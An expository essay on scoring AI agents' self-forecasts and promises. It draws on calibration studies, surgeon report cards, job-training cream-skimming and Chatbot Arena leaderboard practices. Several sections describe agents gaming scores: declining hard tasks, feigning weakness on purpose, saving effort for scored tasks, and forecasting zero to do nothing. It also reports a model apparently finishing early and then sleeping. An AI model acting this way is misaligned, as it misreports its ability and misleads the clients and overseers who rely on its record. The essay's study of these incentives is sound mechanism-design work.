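A self-forecast score gives an agent a reason to state its true chance of success, but the agent has to know that chance first. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) examined whether models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Agents have a harder task because they must predict the result of dozens of steps with tools, and if the forecast is part of a promise, they must make it before the first step.

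Researchers measure the calibration and discrimination of an agent's forecasts. An agent is well calibrated if its forecasts match its results. For example, it completes about 60 percent of the jobs it forecasts at 60 percent. The calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and results after grouping similar forecasts. An agent discriminates well if it gives higher forecasts to the jobs it will complete than to the ones it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. An agent that succeeds half the time and always forecasts 50 percent has no calibration error, but its AUROC is only 0.5.

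### Forecasts made before the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

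*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 longer tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that typically involve several files. Before an agent began, a separate copy of the same model read the task and the code, without running anything, and estimated the agent's chance of success.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine, all with computer-checked proofs.

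| Experiment | Model | Average forecast | Success rate | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

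A client who knew only the agent's past success rate on similar tasks could forecast nearly as well as the scores in the last column. All four sets of self-forecasts scored much worse than that. They also scored worse than forecasting 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25.

The forecasts were still of some use for choosing which conjectures to try first on a limited computing budget. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given itself at least a 75 percent chance of settling, compared with 5 of the other 70.

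Letting the model choose its problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. If its estimates are noisy, the problems it rates above 50 percent will include many that it overrates. Similarly, the task with the longest estimated time is often one whose length the expert overestimated. Agents that choose what to promise will look more overconfident for the same reason, even if they are trying to be honest.

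Overconfidence also tends to grow as tasks get harder. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models on two sets of command-line tasks. On the easier set, the average forecast exceeded the success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, forecasts fell, but success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

A platform can correct for overconfidence if it has enough past results. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled one of the 19 conjectures that it gave itself a 60 to 69 percent chance of settling, so a client should treat a 60 percent forecast from that model on similar problems as about 5 percent. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the forecasts that GPT-5.2-Codex made after seeing the finished work, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. It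 also works only if the agent keeps forecasting in the same way. If a platform halves every forecast, an agent can double its forecasts in response, and an honest newcomer will look half as capable as it is.

### Forecasts made during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents forecast their own success better as they learn more about a task. They asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering forecast no better than the others.

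Kaddour and colleagues found that agents can also lose confidence for no good reason. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through its tasks to 17 percent at the three-quarter mark, which was below its true success rate. The forecast fell nearly as much on the tasks it failed as on those it completed successfully.

In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models answered hard research questions by searching the web. Their stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run. Halfway through, no signal tested, including stated confidence, exceeded 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one benchmark, agents switched to a new line of search at least once in 87 percent of runs, which made their earlier confidence in the old one irrelevant. A client can therefore use such an agent's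 final forecast to decide whether to accept the work, but its halfway forecast is little help in deciding whether to look for a replacement.

Even the final forecast can be poor if the agent is reviewing code that looks plausible. In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, forecasts made after seeing the finished work were slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures than those made beforehand, although the difference could be chance. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced Claude Opus 4.5's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.24. An agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it, according to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which may explain why ordinary reviews are too favorable.

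*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that a model's internal signals predicted success better than its output probabilities in all nine combinations of model and task environment. An owner could use these signals to improve the agent's forecasts, but a client would still see only the number the owner chose to publish.

Newer models forecast their own success better on questions than on agent tasks. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human tester's 0.105, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.251. Opus 4.6 answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.18 if it had stated 76 percent confidence every time. It did better than that because it was, on average, more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

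On agent tasks, some models can overestimate their chance of success while others underestimate it. Three-quarters of the way through the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the average forecast was 45 points too high for Gemini 3 Pro, 12 points too high for GPT-5.2-Codex and 10 points too low for Claude Opus 4.5. A platform therefore can't apply one correction to all agents, and an agent's correction may no longer be right after its owner switches models.

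### What overconfident agents promise

These errors affect which jobs an agent accepts. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts for programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The experimenters picked tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

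The models' decisions were close to rational given their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. After seeing some of its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts and made a profit. It had not become better at telling which tasks it would complete, but it had started to turn down those it doubted it could complete. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. No model became fully realistic about its chances, even after failing about half the tasks it had tried.

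So an agent that breaks many promises may be mistaken about its abilities, and raising the penalty for failure will help only if the agent learns from its record.

### Adding a reward for success

Developers can also train models to forecast better. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a model answers a question, states its confidence, and receives a reward for both. With q as the stated probability and o as the outcome, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

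reward = o − (q − o)²

The first term rewards correctness and the second is the Brier penalty. Apart from a constant, this is the rule Shi, Conitzer and Guo used to discourage sabotage. A model still maximizes its expected score by reporting its true confidence.

The Brier penalty alone would give an honest model an average of −p(1 − p), where p is its true chance of success, so the model could get a perfect score by giving a nonsensical answer and stating a probability of zero. With the correctness term, the average becomes

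p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p all the way from 0 to 1, so an honest model always gains by improving its chance of success.

If the penalty has a weight of k, an honest model with probability p of answering correctly has an expected score of p − kp(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/k. With k = 2, a model does better to give up on any question it has less than a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The log score causes the same problem when p is below about 0.65.

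In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked whether models learn to do this. They trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, under different rewards. They then tested it on questions with some of the source material removed, which made many of them hard to answer. The table shows its accuracy on these questions.

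| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the doubled penalty, the model lost proportionally more accuracy on harder questions, as the formula predicts. Models trained under rewards of this kind sometimes learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of zero, which is the same strategy as that of the agent that promises task C, forecasts failure and does nothing. The doubled penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but eliminated it on another.

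Calibration improves with little loss of accuracy when the reward strikes the right balance between the two. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Rewarding both correctness and calibration gave an accuracy of 62.1 percent, compared with 63.0 percent for rewarding correctness alone, and cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. In a separate run on mathematics, accuracy was 72.7 percent instead of 72.9, and the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

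The training carried over only partly to new subjects. On six other sets of questions, the HotpotQA model's calibration error was 0.21, much better than the 0.46 of a model rewarded only for correctness but much worse than its own 0.03 on HotpotQA. A second model trained only to judge the first one's answers did nearly as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 elsewhere. A platform that did not trust agents to forecast honestly could run such a judge itself.

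These models stated their confidence after working out an answer, but an agent that makes a promise must forecast before it starts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, came closer to forecasting in advance by training agents to state, at every step, the chance that the whole task would succeed. On simulated household chores, the training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering task success. The trained agent recognized from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, which a client needs to know when the agent makes a promise. It was less able to tell whether one attempt at a task would go better than another.

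Part of the improvement came from two simple factors, how far the agent had got and how much it had written. In tests on recorded runs, a predictor given only these factors matched or beat the trained forecasts in two of three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of both factors, the trained forecasts still carried some information, unlike those of the untrained model.

### Value weights and who sets them

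Rewarding success stops an agent from failing on purpose, but an agent that can choose its own tasks still promises task A, because p² doesn't include the value of the result.

The user can multiply the whole reward by the value of the task, V, or only the part for success. An honest agent then earns, on average,

whole reward weighted: Vp²

success weighted: Vp − p(1 − p)

| Task | Brier penalty only | Success minus Brier | Whole reward weighted | Success weighted | Expected worth to the user |
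|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| B | −0.16 | 0.64 | 3.20 | 3.84 | 4 |
| C | −0.25 | 0.25 | 5.00 | 9.75 | 10 |

Both kinds of weighting lead the agent to choose C. However, weighting the whole reward still favors safe tasks because it squares the chance of success. A task worth 8 with a 90 percent chance of success would earn the agent 6.48, more than C, although its expected worth to the user is only 7.2, compared with 10 for C. If the weight applies only to success, the agent's ranking of two tasks can differ from the user's only when their expected worths are within 0.25 of each other.

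The drawback is that misstatements carry only a small penalty. An agent that claims 90 percent for C when it knows the chance is 50 percent loses 0.16 points on average, on a task that earns it nearly 10. If the higher figure helps it win the task, it will accept that loss. When the weight applies to the whole reward, the agent loses 3.2 points for the same exaggeration.

Neither method works if the agent supplies the weights. Its average reward for an honest promise is Vp², which is positive for any task it has some chance of completing, so it gains by giving every task a very large weight. If a platform instead gave each agent 100 points of weight to divide among its promises, the agent would put all 100 on task A, because they would earn 96 there and only 25 on C. Its weights would then show only which task it was surest of, and its forecasts already show that.

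Any score that depends only on success and failure has this problem. The result doesn't show whether the agent told the truth about the value, so the score can't reward it for doing so. The weight has to come from the user or from a measurement of the finished work, as in Oesterheld and Conitzer's share-selling rule. A client's budget could serve as the weight, but an accomplice could inflate it, as in the sham coin sales.

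### Reading a promise made at 60 percent

An agent that promises to finish a repair by Friday might give itself a 60 percent chance of succeeding. This forecast is arguably more useful than a plain yes, because the client can plan for a delay.

Suppose the client will lose $1,000 if the repair is late and can reserve a standby contractor for $300. Reserving one is worthwhile if the agent's chance of failure is above 30 percent. If the agent says yes to every job and keeps 80 percent of its promises, the client should never reserve the contractor and will lose $200 per job on average. Suppose also that half of those jobs are certain to succeed and half have a 60 percent chance of success. If the agent says which are which, the client can reserve the contractor for the doubtful half, and the average cost falls to $150.

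If the two kinds of job had chances of success of 75 and 85 percent, the client would do the same thing for both and the forecasts would be worth nothing. A forecast helps only if it can change what someone does. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, connects this to scoring rules, which can measure the payoff of a person who acts on the forecasts. Bad forecasts can also do harm. A client who believes an agent's forecast of 80 percent when the true chance is 35 percent will go without the contractor and lose $650 on average instead of $300.

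A plain yes can also indicate a probability of success if the penalty for failure is set correctly. Tan and colleagues discuss a quiz that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining to answer, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above t. If t is 0.6, the penalty is 1.5 points, and a yes from an agent that knows its abilities means it has at least a 60 percent chance of success.

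A single forecast can replace many such offers. The reward of correctness minus the Brier penalty equals the average score on quizzes with thresholds from 0 to 1, with low thresholds more common, if the agent answers whenever its stated probability is above the threshold. The same forecast can therefore serve a client who will accept a 50 percent chance of success and one who needs 90 percent.

The opposing view is that a forecast of "60 percent" gives the agent an excuse. If the repair isn't done by Friday, the agent can point out that it never said it would be. No single failure can prove the forecast wrong, and even a long record may not reveal low effort. An agent that could keep 80 percent of its promises, but works only hard enough to keep 60 percent and forecasts 60 percent each time, is perfectly calibrated.

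Under the combined reward, an agent that has stated a forecast of q earns 2q more points by succeeding than by failing. That difference is 1.96 points after a forecast of 0.98 but only 0.2 after a forecast of 0.1, so a low forecast weakens the agent's reason to try. The problem gets worse when the agent prefers to avoid effort. If working on C is as bad for it as losing 0.4 points, it would still do the work for a simple reward of one point per success, which earns it 0.5 points on average. Under the combined reward it would earn only 0.25 on average, so it does better to forecast zero and do nothing.

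An agent that gives low forecasts to excuse its failures should lose business, because clients will prefer one that forecasts 90 percent success and achieves it. But competition also gives agents a reason to exaggerate. Claiming 90 percent when the true chance is 60 percent lowers an agent's expected unweighted reward by only 0.09 points, which may be little compared with the value of a job.

A client could treat the 60 percent promise as two statements, a forecast of the result and a commitment to try. The commitment is hard to check. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to work on tasks for a set time, and GPT-6 Astra came closest to the requested times. But in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, the model appeared to finish the task early and then slept.

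Rewarding the result avoids the need to check effort. If the reward includes the task's value V for success, succeeding is worth V − 1 + 2q points more than failing, where q is the agent's forecast probability of success. For task C, the difference is 20 points if the agent forecasts 50 percent and 19.2 if it forecasts 10 percent, so lowering the forecast barely reduces its incentive to work.

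## Assigned and self-chosen tasks: surgeon report cards, job training and AI leaderboards

Paying an agent by the value of its results works only if someone can value each task, and weighting tasks by difficulty requires an estimate of how hard each one is. A platform that assigns tasks at random doesn't need to know the value or difficulty of each task.

Suppose two agents would each succeed at 95 percent of the easier half of a platform's tasks and 45 percent of the harder half, or 70 percent overall. The first agent takes tasks as they come, while the second takes only the easier half. Their fulfilment rates are 70 and 95 percent, although they are equally able.

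A short formula gives the size of this distortion. For each task, let p be the agent's chance of success, and let a be 1 if the agent takes the task and 0 if it does not. Then, on average,

fulfilment rate = average p + (covariance of a and p) ÷ (average a)

The covariance measures how closely the agent's choices follow its chances. For the second agent it is 0.125 and the average of a is 0.5, so the rate is 0.70 + 0.125/0.5 = 0.95. If the platform assigns tasks by lottery, a is unrelated to p, the covariance is zero on average, and both agents can expect a rate of 70 percent. The platform doesn't have to know which tasks are easy, because a lottery also balances differences that nobody has measured, which statistical adjustment can't correct for.

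The lottery has to decide which tasks the agent does. If the platform only checks a random tenth of the tasks that the second agent chose, it will have less to check and will get an accurate estimate of 95 percent, but that figure will still reflect the agent's choice of tasks.

The same distortion arises when users pick the tasks. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied 7,156 pull requests, or proposed changes to software projects. Projects accepted 82.1 percent of the agents' documentation changes but only 66.1 percent of their new features. Overall, they accepted 61.6 percent of Devin's pull requests and 77.9 percent of OpenAI Codex's. Devin did better on tests (64.7 percent against 59.6), but Codex did much better on bug fixes (83.0 percent against 45.6), so the mix of tasks does not explain the whole gap. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) finds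 a similar range in a wider set of 33,596 pull requests, from 84 percent accepted for documentation to 55 percent for performance work.

A changing mix of tasks can also hide progress. Devin's acceptance rate rose from about 60 to 80 percent over 32 weeks while its share of feature work grew by almost 10 points, so Devin may have improved more than the rise in its rate shows. Comparing agents within each type of task helps, but some bug fixes are much harder than others.

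### Surgeons who could turn patients away

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for patients' recorded illnesses, but surgeons often know more about their patients than the database contains, and can decline those who look risky.

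*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even without such inside knowledge. If weak surgeons do nearly as well as strong ones on healthy patients, a weak surgeon who treats only healthy patients is hard to identify. Results for very sick patients are also less predictable, and an unlucky year can hurt a surgeon's reputation more than a lucky year helps it.

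Dranove and colleagues used the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They measured illness by the hospital care a patient had used in the year before, which surgeons could not alter afterwards. By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7 to 5.3 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere.

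Heart attack patients served as a check because they usually end up in whichever hospital they reach first, so hospitals have little chance to choose them. As a group, these patients did not become healthier, which suggests that surgeons were selecting from a population that was as sick as before.

The data on heart attack patients also cover people who did not have surgery. The share of patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 percent, and the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among those who had been in hospital, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points from a base of 9.4 percent, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5 percent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but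 did not clearly change under the other. Healthier patients' outcomes improved slightly. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Surgeons reported the same behaviour in a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein. Sixty-three percent of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

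Surgeons could also improve their scores by recording more of their patients' risk factors. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that New York hospitals recorded several risk factors more often after publication began. Suppose a surgeon loses 4 of 200 patients and the recorded risk factors predict 4 deaths. If fuller recording raises the prediction to 5, the surgeon's death rate is now 20 percent below the prediction, even though the patients and their outcomes haven't changed. Some of the extra recording was probably honest, since hospitals had little reason to be thorough before.

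In support of the report cards, Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found large improvements in New York's bypass surgery, and other research found that poorly rated hospitals changed how they worked. Dranove and colleagues object that these studies cover only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest, deaths among those they operate on can fall while deaths among everyone who might have needed surgery rise. Public report cards may lead to both patient selection and better care. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that two studies found both. Dranove and colleagues also found some benefit, as sicker heart attack patients shifted toward teaching hospitals.

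### Choosing clients and dates in US job training

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the main federal programme for disadvantaged workers from 1982 to 2000, training centres could earn extra money if enough of their trainees found work at good wages. The programme had funding for less than 3 percent of the people eligible, so centres could easily pick applicants who would have found jobs anyway, a practice researchers call cream-skimming.

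Heinrich found that staff at an Illinois job-training centre favoured applicants who were likely to do well (in Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011, *The Performance of Performance Standards*). But the book's editors think popular accounts overstate the problem. Much of the difference in who took part came from people's own choices and from who had heard of the programme.

Cream-skimming may not have wasted much money either. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used data from an experiment at 16 centres that measured how much the programme raised people's earnings. They found that cream-skimming caused little loss of efficiency and perhaps a small gain. Picking the most employable applicants is wasteful only if they benefit less than others would. The bigger fault was that centres were judged on employment and wages just after training, which did not predict the long-run benefit and in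 some cases were higher where that benefit was lower. Assigning applicants to centres by lottery would have made the comparison between centres fairer, but the centres would still have been competing on a poor measure.

Centres also chose when to report whether a trainee had a job, within a limit of 90 days after training ended. Courty and Marschke show in the same book that centres reported employed trainees promptly and waited to report the others in case they found work. This raised the measured employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 percent.

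At the end of the year, a centre still had some unemployed trainees whose files it could close now or carry into the next year. If it has closed N files so far, E of them for people with jobs, and needs an employment rate of S to win the award, the most unemployed trainees it can add without missing the target is

E ÷ S − N

Suppose a centre wins an award if at least 60 percent of the trainees whose files it closes that year have jobs. It has closed 100 files, and 20 unemployed trainees are waiting. If 65 of the 100 had jobs, the centre can close 8 more files and should hold the other 12 until next year. If 75 had jobs, it can close all 20. If only 55 had jobs, it has already missed the award, so it should also close all 20 to keep them from counting against next year's result. Courty and Marschke found that centres followed this pattern, and that it affected trainees as well as paperwork.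 Trainees gained less at the centres that used these tactics most, and so did people in training in June, the last month of the programme year.

Courty describes a loop in which the government sets a measure, managers learn to game it, and the government revises it. When officials began to measure employment some time after training ended, centres appear to have offered help such as travel money to keep people in work until the follow-up date. Courty, Kim and Marschke found in *Curbing Creamskimming* that extra credit for enrolling disadvantaged groups led caseworkers to enrol more people from those groups, though caseworkers could still choose whom to enrol within each group.

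Koning and Heinrich (2013) found cream-skimming, or favouring clients who are easier to place, among Dutch job-placement firms paid by results, with little effect on outcomes. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004), a survey, found more evidence that performance systems led to cream-skimming than that they made training more useful.

### Publishing only the best AI model

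On Chatbot Arena, a website since renamed LMArena and then Arena, users choose the tasks, not AI companies. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site estimates each model's strength from the models it beats. But companies could choose which results the public saw.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many unreleased model variants and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

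A company that picks the best of many scores gains partly from luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. Variants that differ give the company a wider range of scores to choose from. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

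Arena replied that the gap between identical copies was within the margin of error. It estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any company may test variants, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

Arena is right that fresh votes remove the luck. But its last argument holds only if the company releases the model that earned the score. In April 2025, Meta's entry turned out to be a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized to please human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site said Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did significantly worse.

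LMArena has since tightened its rules. In May 2025, it said it would mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once, so Google's 10 would not have triggered the mark. That September, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* extended a similar mark, "preliminary", to every model that had been tested anonymously before release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required a company that wanted a score shortly before release to confirm in writing that it would release the identical model.

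Singh and colleagues had asked the site to go further by publishing every result and capping the number of private variants, for example at three. Under Arena's newer policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several private variants and withdraw them, but nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun.

An agent's owner could use the same method in a market for promises. Suppose the owner runs 20 identical copies, each with a 70 percent chance of success, and the platform assigns 50 random tasks to each. The best copy will typically succeed on about 82 percent of its tasks, and the owner can retire the other 19. To prevent this, the platform would have to publish all the records together under the owner's name.

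### Choosing most tasks and drawing the rest by lottery

A platform could let agents choose most of their work and score them only on a random share. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a year. It picks 900, and the platform draws the other 100 by lottery from everything clients have posted. Only those 100 count toward its public score. The 95 percent interval around the score is about

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

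where p is the success rate and n is the number of scored tasks. With 100 tasks, this is ±10 points at a success rate of one half and ±9 points at 70 percent. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a 70 percent agent from a 60 percent one, the platform would need about 350 scored tasks from each.

A sample of 100 tasks is enough to show that an agent that appeared to succeed 95 percent of the time really succeeds 70 percent of the time, but it is too small to rank agents of similar ability or to show what each is good at. If the tasks cover five types of work equally, with 20 tasks each, the interval for each type is about ±22 percentage points at a success rate of 50 percent.

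The platform can get more from the same work by scoring every task and weighting each by the chance that it would go to that agent:

score = sum of (1 ÷ chance) over kept promises ÷ sum of (1 ÷ chance) over all promises

Suppose the pool has equal numbers of easier and harder tasks, and our agent always asks for the easier kind. The platform grants the request 90 percent of the time and otherwise draws from the whole pool. The agent then has a 95 percent chance of getting an easier task each time and a 5 percent chance of getting a harder one. Out of 2,000 tasks, its record would look like this:

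| Kind of task | Chance of assignment | Tasks | Kept | Weighted tasks | Weighted kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0.95 | 1,900 | 1,805 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Harder | 0.05 | 100 | 45 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Total | | 2,000 | 1,850 | 4,000 | 2,800 |

The plain fulfilment rate is 92.5 percent, but the weighted score is 2,800 ÷ 4,000, or 70 percent. To calculate the weights, the platform needs to know only the chances it set itself, not which kind of task is harder. The interval is about ±5.5 points, slightly narrower than the ±6.4 from scoring only the 200 lottery tasks.

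Arena already does something similar. It shows some models to users more often than others and says it reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the scores. But reweighting cannot make up for missing results. If an agent has no chance of getting a harder task, no weight can show how it would have done, and a private variant that a company withdraws contributes nothing to the public score.

### When an agent refuses

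Even when a lottery assigns the tasks, an agent can end up with easier ones by declining the hard tasks it draws, so the platform needs a rule for refusals. The table compares three rules for an agent that has a 70 percent success rate and draws 100 easier and 100 harder tasks.

| Rule | Score if it attempts everything | Score if it declines every harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore refusals | 70% | 95% |
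| Count refusals as failures | 70% | 47.5% |
| Give 0.3 of a success for a prompt refusal | 70% | 62.5% |

If refusals are left out of the score, an agent can again raise its score by declining tasks it expects to fail. Allowing only a few refusals without penalty limits this gain. For example, an agent that would score 70 percent on all its tasks can reach at most 78 percent by declining one in ten, even if it perfectly foresees which ones it will fail.

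Counting refusals as failures stops this, but it gives the agent a reason to attempt tasks it should decline, because a failed attempt lowers its score no more than a refusal does. Models already tend to attempt such tasks. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 paired tasks to see whether they declined when they should. The best scored 59.5 percent, and the models generally favoured acting over declining. Skill at ordinary tasks did little to predict skill at declining. Models also took on more jobs than they could do in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment.

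Partial credit for refusing a task is a compromise. If a refusal earns 0.3 of the credit for a success, an agent scores best by refusing any task it has less than a 30 percent chance of completing, and the client can immediately look elsewhere. An agent that refuses everything scores 30 percent, so it should not get much work.

Agents should get full credit for some refusals, for instance when the instructions are dangerous or leave out something essential. A reviewer could decide these cases, or the platform could pass the refused task to other agents and see whether they can complete it. The second method works only if those agents belong to different owners, since copies of an agent run by one owner could all refuse.

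### Extra effort on scored tasks and feigned weakness

If only lottery tasks count, an agent can save its effort for them. It knows which tasks it chose, so it can use ten times as much computing on the lottery tasks. Reweighting reduces this problem because every task counts, but doesn't remove it because some tasks count more than others. In the example above, one harder task counts as much as 19 easier ones, and an agent that knows this will put its effort into the harder one.

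The platform can audit a random sample of the chosen tasks and publish that success rate beside the lottery rate. An agent normally does better on work it picked for itself, so if it keeps 90 percent of its lottery promises and only 70 percent of its chosen ones, the gap needs an explanation. There might be a good one, such as that the agent tends to choose difficult, valuable jobs. The platform can also send lottery tasks through the same channel as requested ones to make them harder to tell apart, although a task of a kind the agent never requests will still stand out.

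Owners can prepare for scored tasks as well as recognize them. Singh and colleagues trained models on data that included prompts and votes from Chatbot Arena. As the share of this data rose from zero to 70 percent, the models' win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to Arena's leaderboard. Tasks drawn by lottery from clients' new jobs are harder to prepare for, provided that training for those jobs means getting better at what clients want.

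An agent can raise its score by pretending to be weak if a platform uses past results to decide which tasks to send. Suppose the platform starts each agent on 20 random tasks and then sends only easier tasks to those that do badly. An agent that fails all 20 on purpose and then does 200 easier tasks will keep about 190 promises out of 220, or 86 percent, compared with 70 percent if it had tried its best. Reweighting can't correct this, because the agent no longer has any chance of getting a harder task. The platform could keep sending every agent some harder tasks, or it could draw the scored tasks without looking at past results, in which case looking weak wouldn't improve an agent's score.

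### The cost of losing specialization

Random assignment gives some tasks to the agent less likely to succeed at them. Suppose a second agent has the opposite strengths, succeeding at 95 percent of the tasks our agent finds hard and 45 percent of those it finds easy. If each does what it is good at, they keep 95 percent of their promises. Assigning every task at random lowers that to 70 percent. Assigning one task in ten at random lowers it only to 92.5 percent, so clients suffer 50 extra failures in every 2,000 tasks in exchange for a fair score. If both agents find the same tasks hard, random assignment causes no extra failures overall, because one of them has to do those tasks anyway.

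The coding agents fall between these cases. Every agent that Pinna and colleagues studied had an acceptance rate above 79 percent on documentation, so assigning those tasks by lottery would do little harm. But giving Devin a bug fix that would otherwise go to Codex could cut the chance of acceptance by more than a third.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) directly compared assigned roles with self-chosen ones. In one arrangement, a coordinating agent gave each of the others a role. In another, agents took turns, saw the finished work of those before them, and either chose a role or sat out. With 16 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, an AI judge gave an average quality score of 0.875 when agents chose their roles and 0.767 when roles were assigned. Two other models showed similar gains.

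Choice was probably not the only cause, because the agents that took turns could also see more. When agents chose roles simultaneously, without seeing each other's work, they did worse than under the coordinator (0.503 against 0.640 with a smaller model). Ability mattered too, since in a separate comparison with fixed roles, free choice helped Claude slightly but lowered GLM-5's score from 0.574 to 0.519. Letting every agent on a platform choose its own work may reduce the quality of the weaker agents' work, aside from any effect on their scores.

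The coordinator was also trying to match agents to roles, which a lottery does not do, so the experiment does not directly measure how much harm a lottery would do. That harm depends mostly on what a failure does to the client. No hospital would assign its sickest patients by lottery to surgeons it had doubts about. For jobs where a failure could seriously hurt the client, a platform could also give the job to a proven agent and deliver only that agent's work, while scoring the agent being tested on its own attempt. The platform would pay twice for those jobs, but no client would have to rely on the agent being tested.

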